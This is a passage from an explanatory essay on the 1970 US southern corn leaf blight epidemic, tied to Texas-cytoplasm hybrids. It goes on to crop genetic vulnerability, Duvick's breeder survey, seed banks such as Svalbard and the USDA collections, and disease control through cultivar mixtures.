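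Four race T strains from widely separated places were sequenced, and all have the toxin genes in the same arrangement, which suggests that race T arose only once. Nobody knows when it arose or where the genes came from, but they are probably old. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found related genes in nine other species of fungi, close together at a single site. They concluded that the corn fungus probably acquired its toxin genes from another species by horizontal gene transfer.

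Race T was a rare strain to begin with, because a fungus cannot often acquire ten working genes. A small mutation in an existing gene, by comparison, can occur repeatedly in a large population. Once race T existed, millions of hectares of Texas-cytoplasm corn gave it an advantage over race O wherever the wind carried it.

### The warnings before 1970

The first reports of trouble came from the Philippines. Doyle recounts that two plant breeders there published papers in 1962 and 1965 about severe damage from the fungus. They had seen this damage as early as 1957 in some of their hybrids, which came from American inbred lines with Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, says the new form of the fungus was discovered in the Philippines in 1961.

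Students at Los Baños, the country's main agricultural college, studied the problem. One thesis, *The reaction to Helminthosporium leaf spot and pollen fertility of crosses*, describes a 1962 wet-season trial that crossed nine local inbred lines with a line carrying the sterile cytoplasm and checked the offspring for disease and pollen. Villareal (1963), in a master's thesis titled *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot*, examined the suspected connection between the cytoplasm and the disease. But using the cytoplasm to avoid detasseling was too attractive to drop, even in the Philippines. Mercado (1968), in *Experimental utilization of T- type cytoplasm to eliminate detasseling in seed production*, was still investigating it as a way to make seed of the country's recommended hybrids.

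After the Philippine reports, Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest US producer of hybrid corn seed, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no reported difference between Texas and normal cytoplasm in the United States. He suggested that the Texas cytoplasm might slightly weaken plants and that Philippine conditions made this worse. Hooker had obtained the inbred lines that suffered in the Philippines. In 1963 he and his colleagues tested them in Illinois with both kinds of cytoplasm and found no difference, so they did not publish the result.

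Hooker had chosen the right plants and the right comparison, but he did not have race T. The two cytoplasms really were equally good against the fungus he used, so repeating the test without race T, even with more plants or in more fields, would have given the same reassuring result.

Strong evidence from the United States came five years later, from a different fungus. In the autumn of 1967 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, examined unfamiliar symptoms on a seed producer's corn near Hancock. He traced them to a species of *Phyllosticta*, and the disease became known as yellow leaf blight. It flourished in the cool, wet spring of 1968. In the seed producers' fields, Worf saw that the mother rows, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted, while the father rows beside them had little disease.

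Mother and father lines differ in many genes, so this was only a clue. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbreds that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and those with normal cytoplasm were resistant. Worf presented these results to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm in seed for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade asked him, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf remembered other members of the trade as open and helpful. He wrote this account in 2020, but he and Arny had published on the reactions of different inbreds in 1970.

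Funk Brothers, a seed firm in Illinois, noticed in 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder strains of blight, and it returned to producing an older kind of hybrid before the epidemic. Doyle does not explain why Funk Brothers acted when its competitors did not. After the epidemic, the company had resistant seed to sell and raised the price by 17 percent.

Race T may have caused an ear rot that appeared on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa in the summer of 1968. Scientists took this for a combination of yellow leaf blight and another known disease. In 1969 ears rotted and stalks fell in scattered fields in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana, but only in certain hybrids. Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois field that September and identified it as a new strain early in 1970. By then the companies had already harvested the seed for the 1970 crop.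 Hooker later said that the companies had learned of the danger too late to warn their customers or significantly change that year's production.

### From Florida to Ontario

The first report of the 1970 epidemic came in February from Belle Glade in southern Florida. By 20 May, southern Alabama and Mississippi had heavy infestations, and by 18 June the disease covered all of Florida, most of Mississippi, and parts of Alabama, Louisiana and coastal Texas. Moist winds carried huge numbers of spores north to Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later to Illinois, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio. By late August the fungus had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

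The fungus spread quickly because its life cycle was short. A spore needed only a thin film of water on a leaf to infect the plant, and tan spots appeared within a day. The fungus could begin to reproduce within 60 hours of landing, and wind and splashing rain then spread new spores to the upper leaves and neighbouring plants. In conditions that favoured the fungus, it could kill a highly susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days. Corn Belt farmers had already sown their fields when the spores approached in June, so they could not switch to other seed that season.

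A few fields showed how corn with normal cytoplasm would have fared. Terry Williams, who had just started as a researcher at Pioneer, gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana, with a new hybrid that the company had not yet converted to Texas cytoplasm. That summer, he told Shike, the field stood out so much that farmers drove from all around to ask what his father had done differently. Badly hit fields in river bottoms and other damp places often yielded only 10 to 15 bushels an acre, when the national average was normally above 80.

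Officials were slow to realise how far the disease had spread. On 1 August the US Department of Agriculture predicted a record crop of 4.7 billion bushels, and a week later it suggested that blight might reduce the harvest by 10 percent. On 17 August, after newspapers reported the disease in Iowa, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged contracts for 193 million bushels of corn, a record for a single day. Some had heard that the country might lose half its crop. The outcome depended largely on the weather over the next few weeks. Humid conditions in early September made the disease worse in the southern parts of Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, but drier weather protected much of the western Corn Belt.

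### How much corn the blight destroyed

Bauer puts the shortfall at about 700 million bushels (18 million tonnes) against a forecast of 4.8 billion. This is consistent with his estimate of a 15 percent national loss, though the yields he gives imply a loss of just under 14 percent. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, gives 16 percent in a conference lecture on the epidemic, but he compares the 1970 yield with that of 1969.

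| Comparison | Expected or earlier figure | 1970 figure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total crop against original forecast (Bauer) | 4.8 billion bushels | About 4.1 billion bushels | 14.6% |
| Yield against July forecast (Bauer) | 83.1 bushels per acre | 71.7 bushels per acre | 13.7% |
| Yield against previous average (Doyle) | 83.9 bushels per acre | 71.7 bushels per acre | 14.5% |
| Yield against 1969 (Pataky) | Previous year's average | 1970 average | 16% |

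All these figures compare the 1970 crop with another number, and blight was only one reason for the difference. Pataky calls it "largely responsible" for the fall. Severe drought in parts of the country also reduced the harvest, and Bauer includes it in his 700 million bushels. A comparison with the previous year also reflects every other difference between the two seasons.

The national average could also hide some of the damage. Hooker pointed out in 1972 that favourable weather had given northern states above-normal yields, which offset losses elsewhere. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and some fields produced almost nothing. Drought losses exaggerated the blight's apparent effect and the good northern harvest masked it, and the national totals cannot separate the two. Roughly 15 percent is a reasonable figure for the shortfall, but no one can say with confidence how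 much of it the fungus caused.

Some larger estimates are hard to defend. Doyle reports a loss of 1.02 billion bushels, which would be 21 percent of the original forecast, but he gives 15 percent in the same passage. Like other accounts, his puts the cost to farmers at about $1 billion. Shike says the disease ravaged an estimated 25 percent of the crop, which may refer to corn that was damaged rather than lost.

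The epidemic destroyed more calories than the potato disease behind Ireland's Great Famine of the 1840s, according to Sidik. Yet American shoppers hardly noticed. The country had corn left over from earlier years, livestock farmers could substitute other grains, and most of the crop survived. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes observed that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

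### Why the disease faded in 1971

The remedy was seed with normal cytoplasm, but there was not enough for the 1971 planting. Companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. By spring, according to Doyle, there was enough new resistant seed for about 23 percent of the crop. Shike's figure is about half, but it includes seed that was only partly resistant. Some farmers paid two or three times the normal price on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload. Others planted grain saved from the previous year's hybrids and accepted a poorer crop.

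The companies sent much of the scarce resistant seed to the South, hoping to slow the fungus on its way north. Resistant seed also went to the parts of Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Missouri that had suffered badly in 1970, while farmers in the drier west and cooler north got more of the susceptible kind. Many Midwestern farmers received blends that were supposed to be half resistant, but one of them complained in June that more than half of his plants had blight.

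Researchers followed the disease through the 1971 season with field visits every two weeks and observations from the air. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and was present earlier than in 1970. By July it had been reported in 581 counties in 28 states. In the last week of August, about 55 percent of the corn acreage in the Corn Belt test area had slight or mild infection. Less than 20 percent had moderate or severe infection, and only about 5 percent was severe. The 1971 crop set a yield record.

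Farmers had planted 5 to 20 percent more normal-cytoplasm seed than forecasters had expected, except in the Deep South, and this certainly helped. But Bauer calls the weather the most important factor. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks earlier than usual, so much of the crop was nearly mature before the blight became serious. Cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August then held back the fungus on the lower leaves, and the coolness also helped the ears fill.

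The maps of the 1971 outbreak do not give a simple measure of how well the resistant seed worked. Companies sent that seed mainly to places where people expected the most blight. According to Bauer, the worst-infected areas of the Corn Belt had planted very little Texas-cytoplasm seed, but those areas could have had high infection even if the resistant seed was protecting individual plants. The paired inbreds in Wisconsin are much better evidence that the cytoplasm mattered, because the two kinds of plant grew on the same site and had the same nuclear genes.

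The lasting fix was to return to normal cytoplasm, and by 1972 companies had multiplied enough of that seed for the whole country. They were again hiring large numbers of workers, many of them teenagers, to pull tassels. They could make the change within one cycle of seed production because they had kept the fertile versions of their lines. They also didn't have to persuade buyers, as the banana exporters did, because nobody would have noticed any difference in the grain.

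The change made seed more expensive. Seed averaged $13.70 a bushel in 1969 and reached $25 by 1974, though the shortage caused part of the increase. *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, a North Dakota State University teaching page, says the first hand-detasseled replacements performed worse than the Texas hybrids. Still, Pataky notes that the average yield in 1972 was 10 percent higher than in any earlier year.

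Without Texas-cytoplasm corn, race T lost its advantage, and race O is again the most common race worldwide. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* reports that breeders in South Africa withdrew the Texas cytoplasm only after an outbreak there in 1974, four years after the American epidemic.

### Was the epidemic bad luck?

Most accounts treat the epidemic as a lesson about diversity. Bruns blames excessive reliance on the Texas cytoplasm and warns seed producers never to narrow a crop's genetics so far again. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, object to the common story that breeders and seed companies made a catastrophic mistake because they did not understand the dangers of uniformity. They call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance that made seed production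 more efficient. They also think the rapid repair, which public researchers made possible, deserves as much attention as the damage. Pataky had himself drawn the usual lesson in an interview with Shike around the epidemic's fortieth anniversary.

Their case is strong for the years when seed companies were adopting the Texas cytoplasm. In almost every plant disease scientists had studied, resistance depended on genes in the nucleus, and Hooker called it "most unusual" for the cytoplasm to decide the outcome. Breeders who kept a varied set of nuclear genes could reasonably believe they had kept the diversity that mattered, and twenty years of use in American fields had given them little reason to doubt it. Later genetic findings also support this view, since a breeder could not have predicted that a corn fungus would acquire ten toxin genes.

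The corn blight did have a rough precedent. Breeders had earlier given oats a gene called *Pc-2*, and a toxin-producing relative of the corn fungus then caused an epidemic, Victoria blight, in the oats that carried it. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* pairs the two epidemics and notes that each followed within 30 years of breeders introducing the trait. Victoria blight showed that a single useful trait, spread across a whole crop, could be the target of a fungal toxin, but it gave no specific reason to suspect cytoplasm, because the oat gene was in the nucleus.

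Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for 1968 and 1969. By the autumn of 1968 the Philippine reports were several years old, and Worf had shown seed producers in a direct comparison that the cytoplasm alone made the difference. Companies still had the winter to plan the 1969 seed crop, which would supply the seed farmers sowed in 1970. Funk Brothers' decision suggests that a large producer could change its methods in time. If more companies had done so, fewer fields would have been susceptible to the fungus.

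The companies had some excuse. Yellow leaf blight was mainly a problem in cool, damp places, and Worf had recommended normal cytoplasm only for vulnerable sites, so following his advice would have left most of the Corn Belt unprotected. A firm that returned to detasseling everywhere would have paid more for a benefit that might never appear, while its competitors went on selling cheaper seed. Iowa farmers later sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the weakness before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The litigation did not establish whether they had. The state's Supreme Court dismissed the case as an improper class action, and some farmers who sued again individually received settlements that covered their court costs.

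The attack by the second fungus, *Phyllosticta*, is the hardest fact to explain by luck. It struck Texas-cytoplasm corn at about the same time as race T, and the fungus makes its own toxin, which acts on the same plants as T-toxin. Condon and colleagues found that the two unrelated fungi had not exchanged toxin genes at the time of the epidemic, which means that each had acquired this rare kind of toxin separately rather than through a recent transfer.

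Condon and colleagues describe this as a coincidence, and it could still be one. Alternatively, strains with such toxins may have existed at low levels for a long time, until the spread of Texas cytoplasm made them common enough to notice. The great age of the genes fits this explanation but does not prove it. If it is right, it was a matter of chance which fungus caused the epidemic and when, but the seed companies' shared choice made some epidemic much more likely.

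Luck also played a part in the quick recovery. Public researchers identified the cause quickly, and by the late summer of 1970, while the disease was still spreading, pathologists had completed the experiments that pointed to normal cytoplasm as the solution. Private companies then needed until 1972 to grow the seed. In 1971, race T was already established across the Corn Belt and much of the crop was still susceptible. The epidemic lasted only one year largely because that summer was cool and dry.

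## Seed banks and breeding reserves since 1972

The corn blight raised concern that other American crops were vulnerable to a similar epidemic. The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) concluded that they were, because farmers depended on so few varieties. According to 1969 figures that the Council reprinted two decades later, one sweet potato variety covered 69 percent of the land planted with that crop, four potato varieties covered 72 percent, and nine peanut varieties covered 95 percent. Six inbred lines were parents of the hybrids grown on 71 percent of corn land.

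The committee behind the report made three recommendations, which Duvick summarises in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984). Farmers should increase the number of widely grown cultivars. Breeders should diversify the cultivars they release and the stock they breed from. The government should collect, store and describe more of the world's crop germplasm, which was disappearing quickly.

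These were sensible responses to a narrow genetic base, but they might not have prevented the corn blight, because seed companies could have made a much wider range of hybrids that all had the same Texas cytoplasm. The committee's measure for corn, the share of land planted with the leading inbreds, would not have revealed the shared cytoplasm.

### Duvick's survey of plant breeders

In 1981 Donald Duvick sent questionnaires to the heads of 125 American breeding programmes for corn, cotton, soybeans, wheat and sorghum to find out what breeders had done about the committee's advice. He received 101 replies, 67 from public programmes and 34 from private ones. Duvick was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred and had played down the Philippine reports about Texas cytoplasm in 1965.

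The table combines these replies with the crop statistics that Duvick gathered from other sources.

| Crop | Land under the six leading cultivars, 1970 | Same measure, 1980 | Cultivars in advanced trials, 1980 | Cultivars in preliminary trials, 1980 | Breeders who called genetic vulnerability serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn (leading inbred lines) | 71% | 43% | 7,642 | 60,625 | 5% |
| Cotton | 68% | 38% | 981 | 2,410 | 7% |
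| Soybeans | 56% | 42% | 6,382 | 46,271 | 10% |
| Wheat (1979 instead of 1980) | 41% | 38% | 4,061 | 15,114 | 25% |
| Sorghum | Not given | Not given | 3,683 | 15,862 | 0% |

Corn and cotton had become much less concentrated, while wheat had barely changed. These acreage figures are the firmest part of Duvick's case because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. However, they are based on cultivar names, and cultivars with different names can be close relatives. Smith, a critic cited by the National Research Council, compared enzymes in 138 corn hybrids sold in 1986 with those in hybrids from 1981 and found the same amount of diversity. Five years is a short interval, but other surveys found that two old sources of breeding stock still dominated American corn.

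The evidence on wheat covers a longer period and is also mixed. American farmers grew 263 wheat varieties in 1969 and 429 in 1984, and the leading varieties lost share to new, privately bred ones. But all 400 winter wheats in one pedigree study descended from 74 ancestors, and most of their germplasm came from a few varieties from before 1919. By 1993 the acreage figures were hard to update because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had stopped recording how much land farmers planted with each variety.

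Duvick argued that replacing cultivars over the years adds a kind of diversity that a count of the cultivars grown in any one year misses. By 1980, new cultivars had replaced nearly all the leading ones of 1970. Deltapine 16, for example, fell from 26 percent of the cotton land to 1 percent. Breeders estimated that a successful corn hybrid lasted about seven years and a soybean or wheat cultivar about nine, and most expected these lifetimes to get shorter. Duvick called this "genetic diversity in time", a term he took from the plant breeder Norman Simmonds. A few years after a pathogen adapts to one cultivar, farmers may be growing a different one.

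Replacing a crop's cultivars protects it only if the new ones differ in the part that the pathogen attacks. Most new corn hybrids of the 1960s did not, because they had the same Texas cytoplasm as the hybrids they replaced.

### Ranks of reserve

Duvick also asked what breeders could use if a leading cultivar failed, and ranked these reserves by how close they were to use on farms. The most accessible were cultivars already on sale. Cotton, soybeans and wheat each had about 30, sorghum had 134 hybrids and corn had 454. Even if farmers were growing only a little of a cultivar, seed companies could multiply its seed very quickly.

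Cultivars in advanced yield trials came next. Breeders would normally drop most of them for failing to beat the current leaders, but in an emergency farmers would accept almost any that happened to resist the new disease. Cultivars in preliminary trials, the next group, were even more numerous but less thoroughly tested. The offspring of recent crosses followed, and wild relatives and landraces, the traditional varieties that farmers selected themselves, came last. Each successive group adds diversity but requires more breeding work before farmers can sow the result.

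These numbers can make the reserves look more varied than they are. Duvick calculated that breeders could make 124,750 different corn hybrids by crossing 500 of their 2,800 tested inbred lines with another 500. (124,750 is the number of pairs within a single set of 500. Crossing two separate sets would give 250,000.) But a reserve helps only if it lacks the weakness of the crop it is meant to replace, and breeders cannot learn that from the number of possible crosses.

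Duvick added that modern growers have two advantages over earlier ones. Breeders who hear of a disease abroad can look for resistance before it arrives, and companies can move seed across the country. In the spring of 1981, when rain delayed planting in southern Ohio and Indiana, seed companies brought in faster-maturing hybrids from elsewhere, and farmers still got a crop before the frost. Early warning is less dependable, as the response to the Philippine reports had shown.

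### How worried breeders were

Ten percent of the breeders said genetic vulnerability was serious in their own crop, 44 percent had some concern and 46 percent said it was not serious. Wheat breeders were the most worried. Duvick thought this might be because new races of rust had repeatedly devastated American wheat during the previous 75 years.

Public breeders were more worried than private ones. Among wheat breeders, a third of those in public programmes called the problem serious, but none of those in companies did. Duvick suggested that public breeders took a longer view, while company breeders judged the risk by their past success against outbreaks. Companies also had an interest in reassuring people about their seed.

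### What breeders found in their own lines

Breeders told Duvick that one of their most important sources of resistance was their own elite lines, the high-yielding stock from which they bred new cultivars. He had expected them to look mainly in landraces and wild relatives. He took their answer as evidence against the common claim that selection for yield had left elite stock with too little diversity to cope with new diseases.

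He gave three examples from corn. When maize chlorotic dwarf virus appeared in the southern Corn Belt, breeders found resistance in adapted inbreds with some ancestry from a Cuban variety. They found resistance to another new virus disease, corn lethal necrosis, in two elite lines descended partly from an Argentinian variety. Sorghum downy mildew then spread to corn in southern Texas, and several inbreds with purely Corn Belt pedigrees resisted it completely, while six lines derived directly from Caribbean and Central American landraces were all susceptible.

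The downy mildew case is good evidence that exotic plants are not necessarily a better source of resistance. The two virus cases are harder to credit to elite stock alone, because the resistance came from Latin American corn crossed into American lines earlier. The National Research Council makes the same point about corn breeders' reports in general. If breeders stop bringing in exotic genes, future elite lines may contain less of this unexpected resistance. By the late 1980s, less than 1 percent of American hybrid corn contained germplasm traceable to sources other than North American landraces and lines.

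Elite stock has a clear advantage for traits such as tolerance of drought, heat or poor soil. Across the five crops, 84 percent of breeders named adapted elite lines as a main source of this tolerance, and very few named landraces. Duvick noted that the newest cultivars gave the highest yields even on soil with little nitrogen, despite frequent claims that older farmers' varieties cope better with poor conditions.

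Breeders also repaired the corn crop after 1970 with material they already had, the normal-cytoplasm versions of their own inbred lines, so they did not have to search a seed bank for an unfamiliar gene. The change replaced one very common cytoplasm with another and did not make the crop's cytoplasm much more diverse.

### How a seed bank works

A seed bank takes samples from farmers' fields, wild plants or other collections and records where each came from. Staff clean the seeds, then dry and freeze them, because most crop seeds live much longer when dry and cold. To prepare the first olive seeds for storage in the Arctic, researchers gathered fruit from a collection in Córdoba and from wild trees across the Iberian Peninsula. They then extracted the pits, cleaned them of remaining fruit and air-dried them, according to Granitto's *Svalbard Seed Vault to Receive First Olive Seeds*. A typical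 storage temperature is about −18 °C, the figure that Polsat News' *Jedno z najważniejszych miejsc na świecie. "Arka Noego" znów się otwiera* (2026) gives for the Svalbard vault.

Frozen seeds still die, only more slowly, so staff periodically test a few from each sample to see how many germinate. If too many have died, they sow some of the remaining seeds and harvest a new supply. They need to grow enough plants to avoid losing the sample's rarer genes, and they have to keep out pollen from neighbouring plots. A collection that runs short of field space or skilled staff for several years can therefore lose much of its value.

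Seed banks also store duplicates elsewhere in case a building is lost. Some crops, including Cavendish and Gros Michel bananas, do not produce useful seed, so collections keep them as living plants or laboratory tissue. These generally need more continuous care than frozen seed.

Finally, staff have to describe their samples. The origin of a sample can suggest where a trait evolved, but a breeder also wants to know whether the plant resists a particular disease, when it flowers and how it yields. Description is often the weakest part of the system. The National Research Council reported that missing descriptions were breeders' most frequent complaint, because they had to test large numbers of samples with little information to guide them.

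### Stored seed and usable seed

Duvick's survey found that 65 percent of breeders used gene-bank collections, 24 percent used them rarely and 9 percent did not use them at all. Corn breeders used them least, at 45 percent. Fewer than half of all respondents were fully satisfied with the American collections. Respondents complained that the collections were poorly described and too small, and that samples were being lost for lack of money to store and regrow them.

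In *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability* (1983), William Brown, the chairman of Pioneer, explained why so much stored seed went unused. The United States already had more than 400,000 samples in its national system, but staff had evaluated few of them. A breeder who screened them all for one trait would have no time for anything else. Most samples were also landraces or unimproved varieties, which had many traits that no modern farmer would accept. An AI developer that kept a safety method in reserve without testing it would have a similar problem if it needed the method quickly.

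Breeders can make a landrace useful by crossing it repeatedly with an elite line and keeping the offspring that carry the wanted gene, a process called prebreeding. Seed companies used the same repeated crossing to convert their lines to Texas cytoplasm. After a first cross and six repeats, less than 1 percent of the landrace's genes should remain on average, though unwanted genes close to the useful one tend to be inherited with it. At one generation a year, the crossing alone takes seven years. Winter nurseries can shorten this, but the new plants then need yield trials and seed production. By then the elite line may be obsolete, since successful cultivars last only seven to nine years.

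This arithmetic applies only to a single gene with a large effect that the breeder can identify in each generation. Resistance that depends on many genes takes much longer to breed, as a century of work on the American chestnut shows. A stored plant with the right genes may therefore be of no help to farmers during an epidemic.

The rust epidemic in pinto beans, which Adams's index had predicted, shows roughly how long a well-organised response takes. After the losses of 1981 and 1982, the USDA assigned a plant pathologist to concentrate on bean rust. By 1988, researchers had identified 70 races of the fungus and tested 1,118 stored bean samples against it. They also released two breeding lines that resisted 33 of those races. Latin American germplasm from an international research centre in Colombia was particularly valuable. By 1993, farmers could buy pinto cultivars resistant to some of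 the common races.

The collections helped, but growers had to wait several years, and resistant seed did not spread automatically. In the late 1980s, susceptible varieties still covered 40 percent of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas, even though a lighter epidemic had struck in 1987.

Maize in East Africa in the early 1950s shows even more clearly why breeders need diversity from elsewhere. A tropical rust fungus reached the region and attacked its landraces, which Brown describes as extremely variable and uniformly susceptible. Harvests fell sharply until breeders introduced resistant plants from the Caribbean and Mexico. The local maize was diverse but lacked the genes for resistance, so a seed collection that held only local maize would have lacked them too.

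Such cases explain why Brown and Duvick, who worked for the same company and were both fairly confident about breeders' abilities, both wanted public collections. Brown thought that, except for plants threatened with extinction, it made little sense to collect much more until staff had evaluated what they had. The exception matters because a breeder can still evaluate a stored landrace in twenty years but cannot collect one that farmers have stopped growing. Duvick saved his "most severe condemnation" for the agencies that funded the collections, and called the country's stinginess about collecting, storing, renewing and describing germplasm inexcusable.

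One proposed compromise is a core collection, a smaller set of samples chosen to represent the diversity of the whole. Staff can describe and test it more thoroughly, and breeders can begin their search there. Critics worried that managers would neglect everything outside the core. The concern was reasonable because, according to the 1993 volume from the National Academies, many collections had never been adequately managed and their continued growth was straining budgets.

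### Svalbard and the international treaty

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside an Arctic mountain, stores duplicate seeds for other seed banks. Depositors still own their seeds and the vault cannot distribute them, so breeders cannot order from it, according to News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026). The vault held 1,401,285 samples after the June 2026 deposit, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 seed banks added more than 16,000 samples.

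The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) made the first withdrawal from the Svalbard seed vault in 2015, because the Syrian civil war had cut it off from its main seed bank near Aleppo. ICARDA grew the returned seeds in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild its working collection, made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019, and sent newly harvested duplicates back to Svalbard. In February 2026 it deposited another 1,164 samples of wheat, barley, chickpeas, lentils and triticale.

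As its founders intended, the vault saved a collection whose owner had lost access to it. ICARDA could recover only the samples it had copied before the war, and it still needed land, staff and several growing seasons before it could supply breeders again.

Ukraine has a much larger gap in its backups. In October 2026 it sent 773 samples to Svalbard, its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). The national collection has more than 154,300 samples, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that material representing about 10 percent of it has gone to Svalbard. An international project also moved 51,000 samples to western Ukraine, where a permanent backup centre opened at the end of 2025.

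Access to another country's seeds depends on law as well as storage. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004, gives breeders in member countries common terms for obtaining samples of many major crops. Ukraine joined in August 2026. The reason given in the treaty's preamble is that all countries depend heavily on crop genes that originated elsewhere. American pinto beans and East African maize are both examples. *How much do countries benefit from one another's crop diversity?*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, examines this dependence.

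Governments also have to keep paying for the seed banks that supply breeders, because the vault's frozen duplicates cannot do this. When the vault received its October 2025 deposit, Stefan Schmitz, head of the Crop Trust, which helps run the vault, called on governments to increase their support.

### The American collections in 2025 and 2026

The US National Plant Germplasm System keeps its collections at sites around the country, which protects it against the loss of any one site. But it depends on specialists, and the USDA's workforce fell by nearly 27 percent between September 2024 and December 2025, according to KBIA's *USDA lost 24,000 workers under Trump, hurting critical resources for farmers* (2026). The Agricultural Research Service, which runs much of the germplasm system, was among the agencies that lost the most employees. These figures cover whole agencies, so they do not show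 how many of those who left looked after seeds.

The department also plans to move two collections from the University of Illinois. The Maize Genetics Cooperation Stock Center would go to Ames, Iowa. It holds 100,000 stocks of corn mutants, some of them a century old and irreplaceable. The National Soybean Germplasm Collection, the country's only public soybean seed bank, would go to Columbia, Missouri. In KBIA's *These seed banks preserve crucial corn and soy varieties* (2026), Martin Bohn, a crop scientist at the university, worries that the new sites lack suitable buildings and experienced staff. The USDA says the restructuring will bring its researchers closer to farmers and put them in more collaborative workplaces.

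Several scientific societies asked Congress to hold hearings before any collection moves. As Martin reports in *Congress Urged to Review USDA Collection Relocation* (2026), they want suitable facilities, enough money and long-term staffing commitments in place first. A move could leave the seeds undamaged but still lose some of the knowledge needed to grow unusual stocks, because the particular people who have it may not move too.

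The department has also decided to close its research centre at Beltsville, Maryland. It says that modernising 11 of the site's more than 400 buildings and catching up on maintenance would cost $500 million, plus $40 million a year. Beltsville is home to the National Germplasm Resources Laboratory, which helps acquire, exchange and document plant material for the whole system. Guarino (2026), in *The NPGS after Beltsville*, welcomes a planned seed distribution centre at Ames but warns that splitting up the laboratory could weaken the links between the collections. As of September 2026, the USDA had not said where the laboratory's staff and duties would go.

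*USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative* (Daily, 2026) reports that the USDA announced $180 million for crop genomics in October 2026 while tightening its budget for the coming year. DNA sequencing could help with the old problem of undescribed samples by showing breeders which ones carry versions of a gene that their elite lines lack. Breeders would still need living seed to test those genes in the field, and several seasons of crossing to use them.

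## Diversity in the field: mixtures, resistance genes and refuges

Seed banks help after a crop has failed, but growers can also plant diversity in the field beforehand so that a new form of a pathogen can attack fewer plants. They can mix cultivars in one field, plant different resistance genes in different regions, combine several resistance genes in one plant, or switch to different resistance genes every few years.

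*Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice* (Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes three levels of monoculture: one species over a large area, one variety of that species, and several varieties that all have the same disease resistance. At the third level, the plants may look different to a farmer, but a pathogen that overcomes the resistance of one variety can infect them all. The American corn hybrids of 1970 had this problem, and a mixture can have it too if nobody checks which resistance genes its varieties carry.

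### How resistant neighbours slow an epidemic

Growers use two kinds of mixture. A cultivar mixture is a blend of existing cultivars that ripen at about the same time. A multiline is a blend of lines bred to be nearly identical except for their resistance genes. Multilines take years of extra breeding, so most growers who plant mixtures today use cultivar mixtures.

Both kinds work mainly by causing spores to land on plants they can't infect. Suppose one field contains equal numbers of susceptible and immune plants, scattered at random, and another contains only susceptible plants. In both, one susceptible plant in a hundred starts the season with a single lesion (a diseased spot that releases spores). Each lesion releases enough spores to start ten new lesions if they all land on susceptible plants. In the mixture, half of them land on immune plants and die, so each lesion starts only five.

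| Generation of the fungus | New lesions per 100 susceptible plants, pure field | New lesions per 100 susceptible plants, mixture | Mixture as a share of pure field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 1/8 |

In general, if a fraction *p* of the plants is susceptible, the disease on those plants after *n* generations of the pathogen is *pⁿ* of what it would be in a field of only susceptible plants. This is a simple form of a model by the plant pathologist K. J. Leonard. Mundt (2002) uses the model in *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management* to explain why mixtures work better against some diseases than others. Powdery mildew of cereals is a nearly ideal target for mixtures because it has many generations in a season and its spores travel well beyond the plant that produced them.

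The model assumes that the fungus never runs out of healthy leaf. In fact, the pure field runs out first and its epidemic slows while disease in the mixture keeps increasing, so the two fields become more alike late in the season. In a wheat stem rust trial with 40 percent susceptible plants, the simple model predicted 75 percent less disease in the mixture than in the pure field. A version that accounted for the limited leaf predicted only 26 percent less, which was very close to the measured result.

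Resistant plants also stand between the susceptible plants and block some of the spores. Spores that land on a plant they cannot infect may still set off its defences, which then stop nearby spores that could have infected it. In experiments from Wolfe's collection, this effect, known as induced resistance, accounted for 20 to 40 percent of the reduction in disease.

### East German barley, 1980 to 1990

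In the early 1980s about half of the barley fields in the German Democratic Republic had severe powdery mildew, and Western fungicides were expensive. The government introduced barley mixtures nationwide. By 1990, according to Mundt, farmers were sowing them on 92 percent of the barley fields, or 360,000 hectares. The share of fields with severe mildew had fallen to 10 percent, and farmers were spraying about a third as many fields as before.

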